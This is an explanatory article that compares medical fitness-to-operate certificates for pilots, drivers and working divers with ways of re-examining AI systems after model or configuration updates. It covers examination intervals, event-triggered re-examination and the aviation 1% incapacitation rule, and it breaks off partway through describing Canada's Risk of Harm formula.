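# Fitness-to-operate certificates for pilots, drivers and divers as a model for recertifying AI systems after updates

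## What a fitness certificate does, and what an AI update changes

Pilots, commercial drivers and working divers need a medical certificate, a time-limited document in which an approved examiner declares a person fit, fit with restrictions, or unfit. The examiner judges fitness to operate, which means being medically and functionally able to do a safety-critical task without undue risk of sudden or gradual failure. Sudden failure includes incapacitation, the abrupt loss of the ability to operate, which a heart attack or seizure can cause. Gradual failure includes worsening eyesight. Some illnesses and injuries require the holder to see an examiner again before the certificate expires.

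Some researchers want regulators to use a similar approach to approve artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety-critical work, such as driving a car or advising on a patient's treatment. One reason is that suppliers often update AI systems, and an update can change how a system behaves without changing its name or version label. A hospital that approved a system in March may be using one that behaves differently by June. Whether a scheme designed for human bodies can handle such updates depends on what the scheme certifies and what an update changes.

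### Licence, skill and fitness

In everyday speech, being "licensed" can refer to permission, skill and fitness, which are separate things. A driving licence is a permission. A driving test measures skill, and an employer that makes its van drivers repeat one every year is running a proficiency check, a periodic test of skill as distinct from health. An eye test checks fitness. Neither skill nor fitness guarantees the other, since a skilled driver can have cataracts.

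US aviation law treats permission, skill and fitness separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the licence, which it calls a pilot certificate, without an expiry date. It stays valid unless the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it, according to *§ 61.19 Duration of pilot and instructor certificates and privileges* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations.

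Pilots must have their skills rechecked at set intervals. The pilot rules in the eCFR require the captain of a jet, or of any aircraft that needs more than one pilot, to have completed a proficiency check within the past 12 months, and one in that type of aircraft within the past 24. (Airlines follow separate checking rules.) A private pilot in a small propeller plane has a lighter requirement, a flight review about every two years with at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground. To carry passengers, a pilot must generally have made three takeoffs and three landings in the preceding 90 days.

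The eCFR's *§ 61.23 Medical certificates* sets a separate schedule for renewing proof of fitness. Meeting one requirement does not renew the others. A captain with twenty years' experience who flew a flawless check last week may not fly today if their medical certificate expired yesterday. A pilot in excellent health whose proficiency check has lapsed may not take command of a jet carrying passengers.

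A valid medical certificate is not enough either. The eCFR's *§ 61.53 Prohibition on operations during medical deficiency* bars its holder from flying while the holder "knows or has reason to know" of a condition that would fail the medical standard, or is taking medication with the same effect. This is the stand-down duty, the legal duty not to operate when one knows of a condition that makes one unfit, even with a valid certificate. It also binds pilots who need no medical certificate, such as those who fly gliders. The duty covers a gap in any dated certificate, because an examiner can report only on a person's condition at the examination. For the months that follow, the law relies on that person to notice when something has gone wrong.

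### Two rules, for two dangers

The proposal to treat AI systems like pilots contains two rules, either of which could exist without the other. The interval rule requires a new examination at fixed dates, regardless of what has happened since the last one, and the change rule requires one whenever certain events occur.

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on clinical AI, recommends that hospitals reassess an AI system at predefined intervals and after material changes to the system, its intended use, the patient population, the vendor or the setting. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, proposes a similar approach for the written instructions that govern an AI system. The instructions would list the events that void them and set an interval after which someone must revalidate them even if none of those events has occurred.

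The interval rule is meant to catch slow decline. Eyesight fades over years with no single event to prompt a new exam, and the person affected is often the last to notice, so only a scheduled date will reliably bring them back to the examiner. The change rule covers sudden changes in health. If a driver whose certificate runs until December has a first seizure in March, the risk is no longer the one the doctor assessed, and the driver should be reassessed without waiting for the certificate to expire.

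Aviation already uses both rules, but weights them differently for aircraft and pilots. Krueger (2025), in slides comparing aircraft certification with pilot qualification, notes that an aircraft's certification needs no renewal as long as the owner keeps up the maintenance, but that a major alteration requires a new approval. Aircraft therefore fall mainly under a change rule, while pilots are recertified at intervals, with a change rule added for illness. The AI proposals would apply both rules to software, on the grounds that it does the operator's job.

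A stored file of numbers does not age, so it may seem odd to worry about slow decline in software. In 2015, University of Michigan researcher Sivak similarly argued in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* that a car either has the hardware and software for a given situation or lacks it, and that experience in other situations will not help. On that view, only a change to the car can make it better or worse.

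The world around the software does change. New drugs arrive, the mix of patients shifts, and a city redesigns its junctions. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that suppliers must keep updating the models inside AI systems because performance otherwise deteriorates as conditions drift away from those the model learned. An interval rule for AI is therefore mostly a check on whether an unchanged system still fits a changed world. Repeating last year's test on an identical system would give the same result, apart from chance, so the examiner needs a test that reflects current conditions. In their 2025 proposal to license medical AI, summarised by Penn LDI (the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute), Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra call for an annual rerun of updated benchmarks.

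The two rules also interact. If a periodic examination finds that a system has fallen behind current practice, the obvious remedy is an update, which triggers the change rule. Ferrario and Hatherley reject stopping updates as a way to avoid this, because the system would then become less suited to its changing environment.

### What an AI system consists of

Saying that an AI system has changed requires knowing what it is made of. An imaginary example is a hospital assistant that reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic dose.

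The system is built around a model, which stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The weights determine how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given the text before it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here perhaps the hospital's own past prescriptions. This changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, produces a different model.

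Around the model sit several other parts:

- The system prompt is a standing text that the model receives ahead of every question. In the hospital it might include an instruction to check kidney function before suggesting a dose.
- Tools are programs that the model can call on, such as one that fetches laboratory results.
- Settings are adjustable values, for instance how much reasoning the model does before it answers.
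- Safety filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that screen what goes in and what comes out.
- Serving software runs the whole thing on the supplier's computers. It routes each request and picks the actual words from the model's probabilities.

Together these make up the configuration, meaning everything that fixes the system's behaviour. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) also counts permissions, data and operating context as part of the "configured system", though it is a proposed method for evaluating AI systems and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

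A change to any of these parts can alter the dose that the doctor sees. Someone tidying the system prompt might delete the sentence about kidneys. The laboratory might switch units, and the tool could pass on the new figures without stating the unit. A stricter filter might block answers that mention a toxic drug, including warnings against it. The model's weights are the same in each case, so a test of the model alone would find nothing wrong.

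Srivastava puts the point in a formula, adapted from earlier work with Sah. For a configured system A, the expected loss per use from one kind of failure is

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

Here F is a failure, H is harm that gets past the safeguards as a result, S is the severity of that harm, and L is the loss. Every factor is conditional on A, so a change in A can change any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant suggests a dangerous dose once in 1,000 requests and an automatic dose check catches nine of every ten. A dangerous dose then reaches a patient once in 10,000 requests. If an engineer loosens the check so that it catches only half, that rises fivefold to once in 2,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

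Zietsman notes that an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, because the serving software usually picks words partly at random. A single odd answer therefore does not prove that anything has changed. "The same system" has to mean one with the same tendencies, and establishing that takes repeated testing.

Penn LDI observes that a medical AI product may rest on one company's model, fine-tuned by a second company and extended by third-party plug-ins. The hospital then adds its own prompt. Quite possibly, nobody in this chain sees the full configuration. Bergman, who published a licensing proposal for clinical AI with Wachter and Emanuel in April 2026, told Penn LDI that federal review of models is therefore aimed at the wrong level, since the clinical risk arises where a hospital deploys the system.

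### Pinned versions and moving names

Most organisations that use a large AI model do not have its weights. They send requests over the internet to a supplier and name the model they want. The model they get depends on the kind of name they use.

A pinned version is a model version that the supplier commits to keeping unchanged. The alternative, often called an alias, is a name that always points to the latest version, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest". OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a newly released or updated snapshot (a fixed copy of a model) behind that name on four dates between 5 May and 6 August 2026. A program that requested "chat-latest" throughout that period would have used several models without any change to its own code. The name doesn't show when the model changes, but OpenAI announces the changes in the log and recommends a different model for production use.

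A model's name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. *Model IDs and versioning*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a pinned version. An auditor could not tell which is which without the documentation. Anthropic said in 2025 that it typically moved the older aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and it advised customers to name a specific version in production.

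A hospital might refuse a newer version that is better on average because it could be worse at the hospital's own task. In 2023, OpenAI gave this reason for pinning a version, writing that the new model had improved on most measures but might perform worse on some tasks. The passage survives in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

Pinning a version fixes only part of the configuration. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a pinned name will stay the same, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 takes in images but kept the model's name, according to its log. Pinned versions are also temporary. Each of Anthropic's has a retirement schedule, so a customer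 who avoids every optional update will still face a compulsory one.

### The comparison at its strongest

The case for treating an AI update like an illness starts with the fact that a fitness certificate records an operator's fitness on the day of the examination. Anyone who relies on it later assumes that the operator has not changed since in any way that matters. For people, that assumption is usually safe for a year or so, because bodies mostly change slowly. The stand-down duty and re-examination after illness are meant to cover faster changes.

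For an AI system, the premise can fail completely, and at a precisely known time. When a supplier replaces the weights, every number in the model may change. If a heart attack is reason enough to re-examine a pilot who keeps the same memory, training and habits, then replacing the operator outright looks like a stronger reason. The certificate described the old operator, so it should lapse until someone has examined the new one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies this reasoning to test evidence. A model update, a revised prompt or a changed search index reopens the question of whether earlier results still hold, and fast turnover of models does not justify assuming that they do.

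The argument is stronger because examiners would have to judge such systems by their behaviour. *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an opinion piece in Aviation Week, defends certifying neural networks the way authorities certify human pilots. On a check ride, the examiner judges the pilot's flying without examining brain activity. But an examiner who relies only on behaviour has no theory of the system's internal workings from which to predict how an altered version will behave, so the evidence applies only to the version that produced it. According to Zietsman, DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools, similarly requires a changed tool to qualify again, to an extent that depends on an analysis of what the change affects, and requires the applicant to show that old evidence still applies.

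An update also affects the people who work with the system. Ferrario and Hatherley describe how users learn over months when to trust a system and where it tends to go wrong, and how that knowledge stays tied to the version they learned it on. A doctor who has found a dosing assistant reliable for adults but unreliable for infants will keep acting on that knowledge after an update reverses the pattern, unless someone tells her.

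## How pilots, drivers and divers are examined and re-examined

A scheme for re-examining AI systems would need examiners, tests, a set interval between examinations, a list of events that trigger an early re-examination, and a way to withdraw approval. The schemes for pilots, drivers and divers have all of these, but the details differ widely. An American airline captain aged 45 sees an examiner every six months, while a British motorist can pass the driving test at 17 and reach 70 without a doctor or optician ever checking their fitness to drive.

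### Pilots

American pilots get their medical certificates from aviation medical examiners, doctors whom the FAA authorises to issue them on its behalf. Of the three classes of certificate, airline captains need the first, most other paid pilots the second, and private pilots the third. Under the eCFR's *§ 67.401 Special issuance of medical certificates* and the sections that follow it, any examiner may perform second- and third-class examinations, but first-class examinations require a specific designation. The FAA can reverse an examiner's decision to issue a certificate within 60 days of the date of issue. If it asks the pilot for more medical information in that time, it has 60 days from receiving the information.

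In the European Union, national authorities appoint the examiners under common rules published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *MED.A.030 Medical certificates* requires an airline pilot's initial class 1 medical certificate to come from an aero-medical centre, a specialised clinic, but allows individual examiners to issue later ones. EASA's *Procedure for the issue, revalidation, renewal or change of an AME certificate* limits an examiner's own certificate to three years. The national authority should inspect the practice before issuing that certificate and confirm that the doctor is still competent before renewing it. An examiner who falsifies records or ignores audit findings faces restriction, suspension or revocation of the certificate. The authority must then be able to review the medical certificates that a non-compliant examiner has issued, and may cancel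 them where flight safety requires it, even if the pilot's health has not changed.

The tests depend on age and earlier results. Britain kept most of the EU's pilot rules after Brexit, and a timetable from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (UK CAA, 2025) shows how they work for class 1. A 35-year-old airline pilot has a medical every 12 months, with a blood test for haemoglobin each time. At that age, an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is due every 24 months and a hearing test every 60. From age 50, the ECG is part of every medical. Pilots with very strong glasses need a full eye examination every two years. Lung function is tested at the first examination and afterwards only if the doctor sees a reason. A certificate issued today may therefore rest on tests done at different times, including a hearing test from four years ago.

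In the US, one certificate can also expire at different times for different kinds of flying. Suppose a 45-year-old captain passes a first-class examination on 10 March 2026. Under the timetable in the eCFR, she may command an airliner until 30 September 2026, do commercial flying that needs only a second-class certificate until 31 March 2027, and fly privately until 31 March 2028. If she were under 40, the first-class privileges would last 12 months instead of six, and the private ones 60 months instead of 24.

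European rules let an airline captain go a year between medical examinations until age 60, when EASA shortens the class 1 certificate to six months. For pilots who carry passengers commercially without a second pilot, the six-month limit starts at 40, presumably because nobody else on board could land the plane. Private pilots face a stricter timetable in Europe than in the United States once they reach 50. Their European class 2 certificate lasts 60 months up to age 40, 24 months up to 50, and 12 months after that. European rules also limit how much time a pilot can gain by being examined just before a birthday. An American private pilot examined the day before turning 40 keeps the full 60 months, but a European class 2 certificate issued before 40 expires by age 42.

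A European or British pilot can renew a medical certificate up to 45 days early without losing any time, because the new certificate runs from the old one's expiry date. Once a certificate lapses, the requirements for renewing it increase with time. A pilot whose certificate lapsed less than two years ago takes the routine examination. After two years the examiner must first review the pilot's aeromedical records, and after five, according to the UK CAA, the examination follows the process for a first certificate.

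American private pilots of smaller aircraft can use BasicMed instead of going to the FAA's examiners. They qualify if they have held an FAA medical certificate at some point since July 2006, and the FAA did not suspend or revoke their latest certificate or deny their latest application. Under the eCFR, they must then take a medical education course every 24 months and be examined by any state-licensed doctor every 48 months. A pilot with a diagnosed condition that may affect flying must be under a doctor's care. In effect, the FAA still sets how often these pilots are examined but no longer chooses who examines them.

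The change rule is clearest in Europe. Under EASA's *MED.A.001 Competent authority* and the articles after it, pilots must get aero-medical advice before flying again when they

- have had an operation or invasive procedure;
- have started taking any medication regularly;
- have had a significant injury that left them unable to work as flight crew;
- have had a significant illness with the same effect;
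- are pregnant;
- have been admitted to a hospital or clinic;
- need glasses or contact lenses for the first time.

For both airline and private certificates, an examiner then decides whether the pilot may resume flying. Anyone could verify most of the events on the list, so the pilot does not have to judge their medical importance. A pilot who has had a minor knee operation must call the examiner even if the knee feels fine. Pilots also have a general duty to stand down when unfit. EASA guidance on medicines recommends trying any new drug or dose on the ground first, and staying off duty for at least 12 hours after a local anaesthetic and 48 hours after a general one.

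The American rule on when pilots must stop flying for medical reasons doesn't list specific events. Pilots must judge for themselves whether a condition would make them fail the medical standard, although the FAA can re-examine any pilot whose fitness it needs to establish.

A change in the job can also require new tests. A European private pilot who adds a night rating must show that they can tell aviation's signal colours apart. A private pilot who adds an instrument rating, which allows flight in cloud, must start taking the hearing tests that airline pilots take.

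The eCFR provides two kinds of exception for pilots who miss a medical standard but can show that they would still be safe. A condition that may get worse leads to a special issuance, which has an end date, and the pilot must show again each time that they would be safe. A static condition, such as the loss of an eye, can lead to a Statement of Demonstrated Ability, which never expires. At each later medical, the examiner only has to confirm that the condition has not worsened. Europe also allows certificates with limitations, and borderline class 1 cases go to the licensing authority's medical assessor, according to EASA (2025).

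The FAA can withdraw either kind of exception if the pilot's health deteriorates, the pilot breaks the limitations, or flying would endanger the public. It must send a letter with its reasons. The pilot then has 60 days to ask for a review, and the FAA must give a final answer within 60 days of the request. If an examiner turns a pilot down, the pilot has 30 days to ask the FAA to reconsider. Refusing to hand over medical records is also a ground for suspension. The eCFR's *§ 121.383 Airman* forbids airlines to use a pilot who lacks a current medical certificate where the job requires one.

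### Drivers

US commercial drivers must see an examiner on the National Registry of Certified Medical Examiners, which the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) runs. Licensed health professionals other than doctors can also join the registry after training and a test. The examiner's credential expires after ten years under the eCFR's *§ 390.109 Issuance of the FMCSA medical examiner certification credential*. The driver's examination covers eyesight (including field of vision and colour recognition), hearing, blood pressure and a urine sample.

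The eCFR's *§ 391.43 Medical examination; certificate of physical examination* gives examiners until midnight on the day after an examination to send the result to the FMCSA. An examiner who sees no drivers in a month must report that too. Examiners must keep their files for at least three years and open them to inspectors within 48 hours of a request.

A driver's certificate lasts at most 24 months, according to FMCSA's *Persons who must be medically examined and certified*. The limit is 12 months for drivers who treat diabetes with insulin and for those whose weaker eye falls below the standard. Drivers also need a new examination if an injury or disease has impaired their ability to do their normal job, even if their certificate is still valid. This rule is vaguer than the European list for pilots, because someone has to judge whether the driver's ability is impaired.

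An examiner who needs more information can leave the decision open for 45 days. Since 23 June 2025, a finding of "not physically qualified" has cancelled all of the driver's earlier certificates. Without that rule, a driver who failed in June could have kept working on an older certificate valid until December. If the driver's doctor and the employer's doctor disagree, the FMCSA can settle the dispute with help from an impartial specialist.

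The Department for Transport's *Introducing mandatory eyesight testing for older drivers* (2026) describes two systems in Great Britain. Under one, bus and lorry drivers need a doctor's examination for their first licence, again at renewal at 45, every five years after that, and every year from 65. Any doctor licensed to practise in the UK can examine them, without the special appointment that pilots' examiners hold.

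Private motorists renew their photocard every ten years, but only to keep the photograph up to date. At 70, and then at least every three years, they must declare that they meet the eyesight standard and state whether they have any of the listed medical conditions. No health professional signs the form, but a false declaration is a crime. Roughly two million people over 70 renew this way each year.

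Between renewals, the system depends on people reporting medical conditions. Drivers must by law report relevant conditions to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which also accepts reports from police, doctors, relatives and neighbours. The agency then usually writes to the driver's doctor, and it can order and pay for a medical test or a driving assessment. In January 2026 the Department for Transport opened a consultation on making eye tests compulsory from age 70. The consultation closed on 31 March, and the responses were still under review according to a Welsh Government notice (2026).

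The EU's new driving licence directive (European Union, 2025) makes car and motorcycle licences valid for 15 years, or ten in countries where the licence doubles as an identity card. Lorry and bus licences last five years. The directive came into force on 25 November 2025, and member states should have the changes in place by 2030, according to The Connexion's *Driving licence changes confirmed across EU*.

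The directive requires a medical examination for every applicant for a car licence or its renewal. But for cars and motorcycles, member states may replace the examination with a self-assessment form or a national system for reacting to changes in drivers' health. If the form suggests that a driver probably has one of the listed conditions, the driver must have an examination. Lorry and bus drivers cannot use the form.

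Eyesight is treated separately, since even car drivers must have it assessed before their first licence. In its briefing *Vision and eyesight provisions in the updated EU Driving Licences Directive 2025* (2025), the European association for optometry and optics (ECOO) welcomes a change in who may carry out the assessment. The old text required a "competent medical authority", while the new one accepts any competent professional authorised by national law.

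Age was the most contested point. The European Commission had proposed medical checks every five years from age 70, but the European Parliament did not support this, trans.info reports. The compromise lets countries shorten the validity of licences and require more frequent checks from age 65. Practice already varies widely. The Department for Transport notes that Italy requires a medical certificate with a vision test every three years after 70, while Denmark requires one at 70, at 75 and then every two years.

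The directive sets stricter rules on withdrawal. A member state must refuse a licence to anyone whose licence another member state has withdrawn or suspended. This is meant to stop people from moving abroad to escape a ban. The conditions for getting a licence back must be proportionate, and an indefinite ban must be justified by the person's conduct or fitness.

### Divers

Divers who work in Great Britain need a certificate from an approved medical examiner of divers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, approves these doctors and publishes the manual they follow, *Medical examination and assessment of working divers (MA1)* (2023). The doctors need a qualification in occupational medicine and training in diving medicine.

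The regulator audits the decisions of the doctors who examine divers. Under HSE's *AMED approval and review process*, a doctor's first approval lasts one year and later ones normally last five. To renew, a doctor submits the anonymised records of at least three divers, and one of the regulator's medical advisers compares them with the manual. The adviser can demand improvements, and serious problems can lead to a short approval or none. Doctors should carry out at least five diving medicals a year and may lose approval if they do none for 12 months. They must also take a refresher course of at least two days every five years. A doctor can appeal within 28 days against a refusal or revocation, which stays in force meanwhile. HSE's *Certificate of medical fitness to dive* explains that the diver or the diver's employer chooses and pays the examiner, which makes these checks more important.

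The annual examination includes a test of stamina because a diver may have to rescue a colleague. In the Chester step test, the diver steps on and off a block, normally 30 cm high, in time to a recorded beat that speeds up every two minutes. The test stops when the diver's heart rate reaches 80% of its maximum, when the effort becomes moderately hard, or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. Software uses the heart rates to estimate the VO2 max, the largest amount of oxygen the body can use, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. A result above 44 supports a full 12-month certificate. For a result between 40 and 44, the doctor issues a shorter certificate or restricts the diver to a particular kind of work. A diver with a result below 40 is normally unfit.

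The pass mark depends partly on the job. A diver who scores just below 40 may still get a certificate limited to aquarium diving with recreational equipment in easy conditions.

Lung function has numerical limits too. The diver blows into a device that measures how much air comes out in the first second and how much in total. If either figure is below 80% of the value expected for the diver's age, sex, height and ethnicity, or if the first is less than 70% of the second, the doctor should consult a specialist in diving medicine. The doctor also measures the diver's breathing before the step test and 5, 10 and 15 minutes after it. A fall of 15% or more suggests that exercise narrows the diver's airways, and the doctor should again consult a specialist.

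There are fewer other tests than for pilots. Routine tests include blood pressure and urine, plus a hearing test at the first examination only. An ECG or chest X-ray requires a clinical reason.

A diver's certificate is valid for at most 12 months. It can restrict the depth, length or frequency of dives, or how far from help the diver may work. Divers must bring the record of their last examination unless they return to the same doctor. If the record is missing, the doctor must treat the visit as an initial examination and do the full set of tests. The rule makes sense because the manual asks doctors to look for changes over time, which they can't do without earlier results.

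A diver must also return to an examiner before going back to work after certain health problems. HSE gives as examples a disorder of the lungs, heart, nervous system or ears, including decompression illness, and any other condition that keeps the diver off work for more than 14 days. The 14-day rule covers unlisted illnesses because it depends only on time off work. Passing the return-to-work assessment does not postpone the next annual examination.

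For some conditions, no test is enough until time has passed. After a stroke, a diver needs at least 12 months without further problems. After a single seizure with no known cause, a diver may become fit again after five years without another seizure and without treatment. For other seizures, except those caused by fever in early childhood, the period is ten years. Even a mild head injury requires at least four weeks without diving. An examination cannot show the risk of a second seizure, and only a long period without one suggests that the risk is small.

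Working divers must also stop diving when they are unfit, and the manual sets a measurable limit for those with asthma. Divers with asthma must record twice a day how fast they can blow out air, and stay out of the water if that speed has dropped by more than 10% from their usual best within the past 48 hours. A diver who disagrees with an unfit or restricted certificate, or with the revocation of a certificate, has 28 days to appeal to the regulator.

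Recreational diving relies on self-declaration. The *Diver Medical Participant Questionnaire* (2026), which the Undersea and Hyperbaric Medical Society helped to write, contains ten questions to be answered before a scuba or freediving course. Anyone who answers "no" to all ten needs no medical evaluation. A "yes" to any of the three questions on poor exercise tolerance, surgery and prescription medicines requires an evaluation by a doctor. A "yes" to any of the other seven leads to more detailed questions, and a "yes" to any of those also requires an evaluation. The doctor, who need not have any training in diving medicine, can only approve or not approve the person, with no option for restrictions.

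### The regimes side by side

| Operator | Who examines | How long it lasts | What forces an earlier examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline captain | FAA examiner designated for first class | 12 months under 40, 6 from 40 | FAA decision to re-examine; otherwise the pilot's own judgement |
| US private pilot, third class | Any FAA examiner | 60 months under 40, 24 from 40 | Same as for captains |
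| US private pilot, BasicMed | Any state-licensed doctor | 48 months, with a course every 24 | Pilot's own judgement |
| EU or UK airline pilot | Aero-medical centre, later also an individual examiner | 12 months, 6 from 60 | Seven listed events |
| EU or UK private pilot, class 2 | Aero-medical centre or examiner | 60 months under 40, 24 in the forties, 12 from 50 | Seven listed events |
| US commercial driver | Examiner on the National Registry | 24 months, 12 for some conditions | Injury or disease that impairs normal work |
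| British bus or lorry driver | Any doctor licensed in the UK | Medical at entry, at 45, then every 5 years; yearly from 65 | Report to the DVLA, which may order tests |
| British private driver | Nobody; declaration from age 70 | Until 70, then at most 3 years | Report to the DVLA, which may order tests |
| EU lorry or bus driver | Health professional under national law | 5 years | Depends on the country |
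| EU private driver | Health professional, or self-assessment | 15 years, or 10 if also an identity card | Depends on the country |
| British working diver | Doctor approved by the HSE | 12 months | Named disorders, or more than 14 days off work |
| Recreational diver | Nobody, unless certain answers are "yes" | One form before a course | Diver's own judgement |

How often people are examined depends more on the stakes than on their health. The same 45-year-old needs an examination every six months to command an American airliner and every two years to fly a private plane. A reason for this appears in the eCFR, which requires the FAA to consider a private pilot's freedom to accept risks to themselves that would be unacceptable in paid flying.

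### Skill, and a change of machine

Renewing a driving licence almost never requires a driving test. Under the European Union directive, renewal depends on continued physical and mental fitness and on living in the country that issues the licence. The directive encourages but does not require refresher courses for experienced drivers, partly because of new driver-assistance technology. Even EU lorry and bus drivers, who must complete 35 hours of further training every five years, face no EU-wide test afterwards. Someone who passed the driving test in 1990 may therefore drive a car with software that did not exist then. The exceptions concern the type of vehicle. For instance, a car driver needs extra training or a further test to tow a heavy trailer that brings the combination above 3,500 kg.

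Commercial pilots repeat their skill tests throughout their careers. A US airline captain working under the standard rules must pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, about halfway between checks, either take another or complete a simulator course. European airlines check their pilots every six months. These checks are separate from the medical system. According to the eCFR, a pilot can take one in a simulator without holding a medical certificate.

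Pilots also need a type rating, an entry on the licence for one type of aircraft, to fly certain aircraft. In the US, this includes every jet and any aircraft above 12,500 pounds. Pilots earn the rating by passing a test in that type or its simulator. Even a captain with 10,000 hours on one type of airliner needs a new rating to fly another.

Manufacturers keep changing their aircraft, however, and a full new rating for every variant would be wasteful. Pilots usually take differences training instead, which covers only what separates the new variant from the one they already fly. This is the closest that human licensing comes to re-testing after an update, although the machine has changed rather than the operator. The FAA grades the differences from A to E. Pilots can learn level A differences by reading. Level B needs a computer course or similar instruction, level C a device for practising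 with particular systems, and level D one for practising whole manoeuvres. Level E needs a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and normally means a separate type rating.

This procedure works only if the regulator grades the change correctly. The FAA put the Boeing 737 MAX at level B for pilots of the previous 737, so they could switch after a short computer course without any simulator session. The course did not mention MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set the training level. The FAA had a working procedure for deciding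 how much re-testing a change required, but it relied on the manufacturer to describe the change.

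## How the acceptable risk of failure is calculated

Even a healthy 30-year-old can have a first seizure, so requiring zero risk would leave nobody certified. All these schemes therefore accept some chance that a certified person will collapse on the job. Aviation doctors once grounded anyone with an identifiable medical risk. *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019) describes how aviation lost too many experienced crew members as a result. The "1% rule" for airline pilots and Canada's Risk of Harm formula for drivers with heart disease now put a figure on the tolerable risk.

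### The 1% rule

In 1973 Ian Anderson, a British doctor working in Canada, proposed that doctors accept about as much risk from a pilot's illness as engineers accepted from the aircraft, which was then one fatal accident in ten million flying hours. Gray and colleagues credit Tunstall-Pedoe with turning this idea into a limit for individual pilots, at a British workshop on aviation cardiology in 1984.

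The target for illness ended up a hundred times stricter than Anderson's figure. Evans (2009), then head of aviation medicine at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, explains why in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*. The target for fatal accidents from all causes is one in ten million flying hours. Any single system, such as the engines or the pilots, may account for at most a tenth of those accidents. Because most accidents that pilots cause come from mistakes, illness is allowed only a tenth of the pilots' share, or at most one fatal accident in a billion flying hours.

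How often can a pilot become incapacitated without breaching that target? *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of ICAO's medical manual, works it out for an aircraft with two pilots:

1. Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year. A year has 8,760 hours, which the rule rounds to 10,000, so the chance in any one hour is 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.
2. A flight lasts an hour, and only the first three and last three minutes are critical. Incapacitation strikes at random, so one case in ten falls in those six minutes.
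3. The other pilot fails to take over in one critical case in 100.

Multiplying the three gives the target:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A pilot whose yearly risk is above 1% is therefore unfit for this work.

The one-in-100 figure comes from a British airline's simulator study, published in 1984. The airline staged more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments during routine checks. Nothing else went wrong in about 800 of them, and one in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash. Crews in a simulator half expect trouble, so the rule assumes that crews on real flights would crash four times as often.

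The second step also relies on the other pilot, because it treats the remaining 54 minutes as harmless on the assumption that someone else can always land the aircraft. With only one pilot, both reductions disappear and the risk is a thousand times higher. ICAO's manual therefore says the rule cannot apply to a pilot who flies the public alone. Some countries do apply it to private pilots, for whom they accept a lower level of safety.

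Most pilots are well below the limit. *The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots* (Evans and Radcliffe, 2012) reports 40 incapacitations, on and off duty, among 16,145 British commercial pilots in 2004, a rate of 0.25%. An FAA study cited in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* found about 0.6 in-flight incapacitations per million flight hours among US airline pilots.

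### The FAA's new figures

In *Refreshing the "1% Rule"*, a set of FAA slides, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) rechecked each step with newer data. They put the typical flight at two hours and the critical portion, spent below 1,500 feet, at 3% of flight time instead of 10%. The hourly risk rose slightly, to 1.17 in a million. They tried three values for the probability that the other pilot fails to take over, which were 0.0025 (the raw simulator result), 0.005, and 0.01 (the traditional value).

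With the traditional value, the result is 0.00000117 × 0.03 × 0.01, or 3.51 fatal accidents in ten billion hours. (One slide prints 3.1, but another prints 3.51, which matches the inputs.) That is about a third of the rate the old rule allows, so a pilot with a yearly risk of 2.8% would still meet it.

The slides also grade the results under the FAA's general risk policy. A low risk needs no active management and a medium risk needs monitoring, while a high risk needs measures to reduce it and a senior official's approval. In fatal accidents per billion flight hours, the results are:

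| Pilot's yearly risk | Takeover fails 0.25% of the time | Takeover fails 0.5% of the time | Takeover fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.088 (low) | 0.176 (medium) | 0.351 (medium) |
| 2% | 0.176 (medium) | 0.351 (medium) | 0.702 (medium) |
| 5% | 0.439 (medium) | 0.878 (medium) | 1.76 (high) |

The total risk depends as much on how reliably a colleague can take over as on the pilot's health. If a pilot's risk doubles from 1% to 2%, the total stays the same as long as the colleague is half as likely to fail to take over. Yet Greenhaw and Tvaryanas list their figure for the colleague's reliability among their weakest assumptions, and suggest repeating the simulator study.

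The FAA had not used the 1% rule at the time of the slides. Canada's transport authority accepted a yearly risk of 2%, or 5% for a pilot flying with a certified safety copilot.

### The Risk of Harm formula

Canadian heart specialists worked in the opposite direction. Instead of choosing a target and deriving a limit from it, they calculated the risk that Canada already tolerated from one group of drivers and applied it to everyone else. An annex to the British Ombudsman's *Driven to despair* reproduces their formula:

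RH = TD × V × SCI × Ac

- RH is the risk of harm, the chance that the driver's heart condition will lead to someone else's death or injury within a year.
- TD is the share of time spent driving, 0.25 for the average commercial driver and 0.04 for the average private one.
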